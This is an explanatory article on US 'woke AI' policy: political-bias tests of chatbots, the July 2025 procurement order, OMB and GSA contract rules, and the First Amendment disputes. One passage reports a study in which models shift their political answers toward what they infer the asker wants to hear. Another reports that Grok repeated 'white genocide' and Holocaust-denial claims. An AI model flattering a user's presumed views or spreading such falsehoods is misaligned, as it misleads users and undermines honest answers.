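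Results for Grok vary the most across tests. It was among the most even-handed models in Anthropic's test, but when Hall and colleagues repeated their survey in late summer 2025, Americans rated it the most left-leaning of the major models. *PoliticsBench* (2026), which tests models in role-play scenarios, found that seven of eight models leaned left and that Grok leaned slightly right, though not by a statistically significant amount. The tests may have used different versions of Grok, and they certainly measure different things. A model can help both sides equally when they ask for arguments and still lean one way when asked for its own view.

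A model's answers to political questions also depend on who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models standard political questionnaires and varied only how the asker introduced themselves, collecting 30,990 responses. On 500 strongly partisan questions with no introduction, the models answered more like Democrats than Republicans 70–77% of the time. That share fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose by much less, to 85–93%, when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

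The researchers then asked the models which answer someone wanted to hear when they asked an ordinary question without identifying themselves, and the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the left lean is real under standard test conditions but partly reflects a guess about the audience. They are cautious about the audience explanation because a model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports a similar pattern across ten models and three countries. A single score for a model's politics is therefore a poor guide to what a particular user will see.

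None of these tests can show whether anyone slanted a model on purpose. A slant can come from the training text, from the human ratings that companies use to refine a model, or from direct instructions, and the answers may look the same in each case. Grok's results are a reason not to infer intent from slant, because xAI belongs to Elon Musk, who campaigns against "woke AI". Companies' training instructions, or admissions like Google's, would be better evidence. Anthropic, which has published some of its instructions, rewards Claude during training for answers that wouldn't identify it as conservative or liberal. That is also deliberate steering, though its goal is neutrality, and a company would have trouble removing a slant from its model any other way.

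## How the July 2025 order turned the phrase into a rule for federal buyers

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order requires federal agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind chatbots) developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles".

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* covers only what federal agencies buy, so a company can still sell any model it likes to everyone else. In the opening section, Trump writes that the federal government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in ...". People who drop "in the Federal Government" from the title often mistake the order for a general ban on "woke AI".

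### The link to the January order

The two orders are connected through the Action Plan, which the White House released on the same day as the procurement order. The plan recommended that agencies sign contracts only with developers that keep their models objective and "free from top-down ideological bias", as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The term "top-down" is new and suggests that the concern was developers deliberately steering their models, rather than a slant that a model picks up from its training text.

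The plan also recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, according to the R Street Institute's *Trump's Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem*. The framework is a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. Removing the references to misinformation fits poorly with a rule about truthfulness, since false output is one of the risks of AI.

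The procurement order doesn't cite the January order. Trump wrote that it builds on Executive Order 13960, his December 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government. The evidence of a link is the similar wording. The procurement order warns about "ideological biases or social agendas" in AI models, and the January order called for systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The law firm Covington's *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025) treats the orders as one program, placing the restriction on "woke" tools within a strategy for "global AI dominance". That describes the politics well, but the orders are legally separate, so the procurement order would remain in force if a later president revoked only the January order.

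### The two principles

The Unbiased AI Principles are:

- Truth-seeking. An LLM must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality. An LLM must be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

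The exception at the end of the neutrality principle requires transparency, and Trump told OMB to let vendors meet that requirement by disclosing documents such as evaluations or the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. A developer that deliberately biases its model and tells users about it therefore has a good argument that it complies, at least with that part of the principle. OMB also had to "avoid over-prescription", account for technical limits, and make exceptions as appropriate for national security systems.

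The opening section is much less even-handed. Trump calls DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI" and counts four things as DEI:

- suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex
- manipulating how models represent race or sex
- incorporating concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism
- discriminating by race or sex

Distorting a fact makes an answer inaccurate whatever the motive, but incorporating a concept might not, because a chatbot can explain critical race theory accurately. The order names no right-wing ideology. David Sacks, who designed the order with White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, told reporters that "really DEI is the main one", according to Axios.

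Trump gives three examples without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures, which resembles the Gemini episode. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. A third answered that a user shouldn't "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Two of the three examples concern images, but the purchasing rule covers only models that answer in ordinary language, and agencies decide whether to apply it to other kinds.

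The order's operative text reassured some readers who disliked its rhetoric. Neil Chilson of the right-leaning Abundance Institute had worried that the order would be too prescriptive, but afterwards called those concerns "overblown", according to a news report reprinted by Jewish World Review. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI, a nonpartisan think tank, disliked the "styling" but found the text "pretty reasonable".

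### What vendors have to disclose

OMB's guidance was due on November 20, 2025, and came three weeks late. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, known as M-26-04, repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". When an agency seeks to buy an LLM, it must request four things from the vendor:

1. The acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses.
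2. A model, system or data card, which typically summarizes training, known risks and test results.
3. Resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides.
4. A way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox.

Under M-26-04, an agency that wants more assurance may also ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output that safety filters block, changes made to satisfy foreign regulators, and bias test results. Because these requests are optional, a vendor might never have to provide its test results, although the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that vendors must measure and disclose political bias.

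The requirements apply to any LLM purchase that an agency starts after December 11, 2025. Agencies should amend existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending them. They had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise. It exempts national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to apply it to them too. It doesn't require the same paperwork for free open-source models.

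Hickok (2026), whose Center for AI and Digital Policy campaigns for stronger safeguards, argues in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that this is too weak. Hickok points out that OMB set no minimum level of detail for the cards and didn't require independent testing, so vendors largely assess themselves. Hickok also objects that complaints about bad outputs go to the vendor and not the government. M-26-04 partly addresses this by requiring agencies' own procedures to include a way for their staff to report violations.

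### The contract clause

Sacks had said in July 2025 that the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the contracts other agencies buy through, would write standard language for vendors. GSA published its first draft in March 2026 and a final version at the end of September. The demands on contractors changed each time:

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
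| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure the model follows the principles | Must ensure it | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Ideological neutrality | Required, with DEI named as a dogma | Required, without naming DEI | Requirement removed |
| Testing by the government | Allowed, using its own benchmarks | Allowed | Allowed, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
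| Costs of removing a model after termination | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Contractor pays, up to a cap set in the contract | Contractor pays, up to 25% of the affected order |

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), went further than Trump's order by applying the principles to AI systems in general and leaving out the exception for judgments that users prompt or can see. In June GSA also dropped the qualifier about "commercial efforts". According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), a contractor could then no longer use an AI provider's commercial practices as an excuse.

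That was a serious problem for companies that sell products built on someone else's model. Contractors told GSA that these companies "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, 2026). *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Microsoft were among the large technology companies that objected to the June draft. Four advocacy groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and EPIC, asked GSA to remove the principles altogether. They called the provision technically infeasible and open to political misuse because GSA hadn't explained how to measure terms like "objectivity", according to EPIC's summary (2026).

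GSA mostly gave way and dropped the ban on building in "partisan or ideological judgments" from the final clause, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" and that the changes showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually" (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*).

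Contractors must still hand over, on request, documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", though the clause no longer lists those principles. The government can suspend use of a model at any time. EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, supports testing models for bias but told Will that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people".

The final clause also seems to fall short of what Trump ordered. The procurement order directs agencies to require compliance with both principles in every new LLM contract, and M-26-04 requires contract terms that address compliance. GSA's clause now covers roughly the first principle, so an agency that follows the order closely would probably have to add its own neutrality term. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and GSA planned to add it to its largest contract program on November 6, according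 to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Formal rulemaking is still to come.

### Whether anyone has lost a contract

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government a model that isn't truthful "are pretty harsh". As of late March 2026 the administration had not imposed any, according to Hickok.

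xAI's Grok was the obvious test case. A coalition including Hickok's group told OMB that Grok had promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and repeated Holocaust denial talking points, which would be a clear failure of truth-seeking. The administration kept expanding its use of Grok. Because it hadn't penalized any other vendor either, the evidence at that point fits a general lack of enforcement, though the expansion could also be read as favoritism toward Elon Musk's company.

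Grok's contract also predates the guidance. xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply the model for 18 months at $0.42 per agency, and OMB asked agencies to amend such contracts only where practicable. Prices this low would weaken the financial penalty in GSA's final clause. If an order cost 42 cents, a 25% cap would limit the vendor's share of the removal costs to about ten cents, so losing the government as a customer would hurt the vendor more.

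One AI company, Anthropic, did lose government business, but over the limits it placed on the use of its models rather than over whether their answers leaned left. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) describes how the government told agencies in early 2026 to stop using the models after a dispute about what the military and other agencies could do with them. GSA's March draft, released soon afterwards, would have barred models from refusing government requests because of a vendor's own policies. GSA removed that provision in June.

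### State laws on algorithmic discrimination

On December 11, 2025, the day OMB issued M-26-04, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on state AI laws. The order, as quoted by Jipping and Malcolm, aims to "sustain and enhance the United States' global AI dominance" through a light national framework. The quoted words come almost verbatim from the January order.

The theme of bias reappears in section 7. Trump told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to issue guidance arguing that federal law overrides certain state AI laws. Those presumably include Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, according to commentary by the Institute for Law & AI. The argument seems to go like this:

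1. Federal law prohibits deceiving customers.
2. A state law against discriminatory outcomes may push a developer to change what its model would otherwise have said.
3. If the original output was true, the changed output is deceptive.
4. A company cannot obey both laws, so the federal one wins.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, which often fails. In the earlier example of a hiring model that wrongly rejected qualified women, adjusting the scores made the model more accurate, so a state law that required the adjustment would have reduced deception. The argument works better where a state would force a developer to recommend unqualified people to equalize the numbers. Even then, it isn't clear that a score used inside a company deceives a customer.

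The order gives federal agencies no new legal powers over state laws, as the Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy institute, explains. To challenge a state law in court, the Justice Department would need to rely on a statute or the Constitution. In section 8, Trump asked his advisers to draft legislation for Congress that would override conflicting state laws, which suggests the White House knew an executive order wouldn't be enough.

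This is more ambitious than the July procurement order, which did not regulate the private market. State discrimination laws govern how private employers, landlords and lenders use AI.

### The First Amendment dispute

Law professor Alan Rozenshtein concluded in Lawfare in August 2025 that the procurement order is "likely constitutional" and that its principles are reasonable, "if imperfectly articulated". In a passage reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order*, he attributed the order's mix of "MAGA rhetoric and technocratic policy" to trying to make "rational policy under an irrational regime".

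The argument that the order is constitutional has three premises. First, the government may decide what it buys. An agency that hires someone to write its leaflets can insist that they be accurate and nonpartisan, and it can demand the same of software. Second, the order applies only to purchases, so a company that refuses the terms loses a sale but pays no fine. Third, vendors can meet much of the neutrality requirement by disclosing how they built the model, without changing it.

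Critics can accept the first premise and still object, because the government may not use its money to control what a recipient says outside the funded program. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule on those grounds. The rule required groups receiving federal funds to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The procurement order may raise a similar problem for AI companies.

The Brennan Center argues that the order's effects will reach the public. Companies build their consumer products on the same models they sell to agencies, so a student asking ChatGPT about climate change is likely to get an answer similar to the one an Environmental Protection Agency official would get. The order is also vague about who decides what counts as ideological. Route Fifty's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025) quotes an expert who said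 the ambiguity "pulls all the power to decide what's acceptable into the administration".

DEI is the only ideology the order names, and Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* recounts Trump's boast that his plan made it "uncool to be woke". This suggests the administration had a particular viewpoint in mind. Courts are suspicious when the government penalizes one side of a debate. In May 2026, in Thakur v. Trump, a federal appeals court ruled that the administration had probably violated the First Amendment by canceling academic grants because of the recipients' perceived views on DEI and environmental justice. Volokh (2026), in *First Amendment Likely Precludes Trump Administration's Canceling DEI-Promoting Contracts, Ninth Circuit Rules*, cautions that the law on conditions attached to subsidies is complicated. The ruling also concerned grants, which support the recipient's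 own research and speech. An agency that buys a chatbot for its staff is getting a tool for its own work, so the ruling helps critics only if an agency rejects a vendor because of the vendor's opinions.

Objections have come from the right as well. R Street, a free-market think tank, supports much of the Action Plan but warns that the procurement order may be government overreach and could undo some of the plan's benefits. The concern is more about policy than constitutional law. The order adds a burden on AI companies when the government has promised to remove them, and a later administration could use the same contract terms to pursue its own idea of neutrality.

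Suppose a vendor sells one model to both agencies and the public, and an official complains that its answers about race are ideological. The vendor could respond in three ways:

- It discloses the model's instructions and test results. Customers outside government get the same answers as before, so the order hardly affects the vendor's speech to them.
- It gives the government version a different system prompt. Only agencies see the change, and the vendor is supplying what its customer asked for.
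- It retrains the underlying model. Everyone's answers change, which is the outcome the Brennan Center fears.

The text allows the first response in many cases and doesn't rule out the second, which supports Rozenshtein. But it also gives critics some support. Agencies may buy only models "developed in accordance with" the principles, and M-26-04 applies however the agency will deploy or modify the model. An official could read this to mean that a neutral government version isn't enough if the underlying model is "woke". If the agency then refused the contract unless the vendor retrained the model for everyone, the comparison with the HIV case would be strong, although how far a model's answers count as the company's own speech is still open to argument.

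A proposal made during the Anthropic litigation would make such a refusal harder to defend. Tech Policy Press' *Expressive Governance Is a First Amendment Threat Hiding in Plain Sight*, written by someone who filed a brief in the case, argues that courts should require clear authorization from Congress before officials use discretionary powers in ways that burden speech. The procurement order names no specific statute as its basis, so it would be vulnerable under that test, but the test is not current law.

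The order therefore looks constitutional as written, but some ways of applying it would not be. The hardest case for a court is a vendor that chooses to retrain the model it sells to both the government and the public because it fears losing federal customers and keeping two versions is expensive. The public would get different answers, but no official would have made a decision that anyone could challenge. The Brennan Center also considers it possible that companies will instead advertise their models as neutral and change very little.
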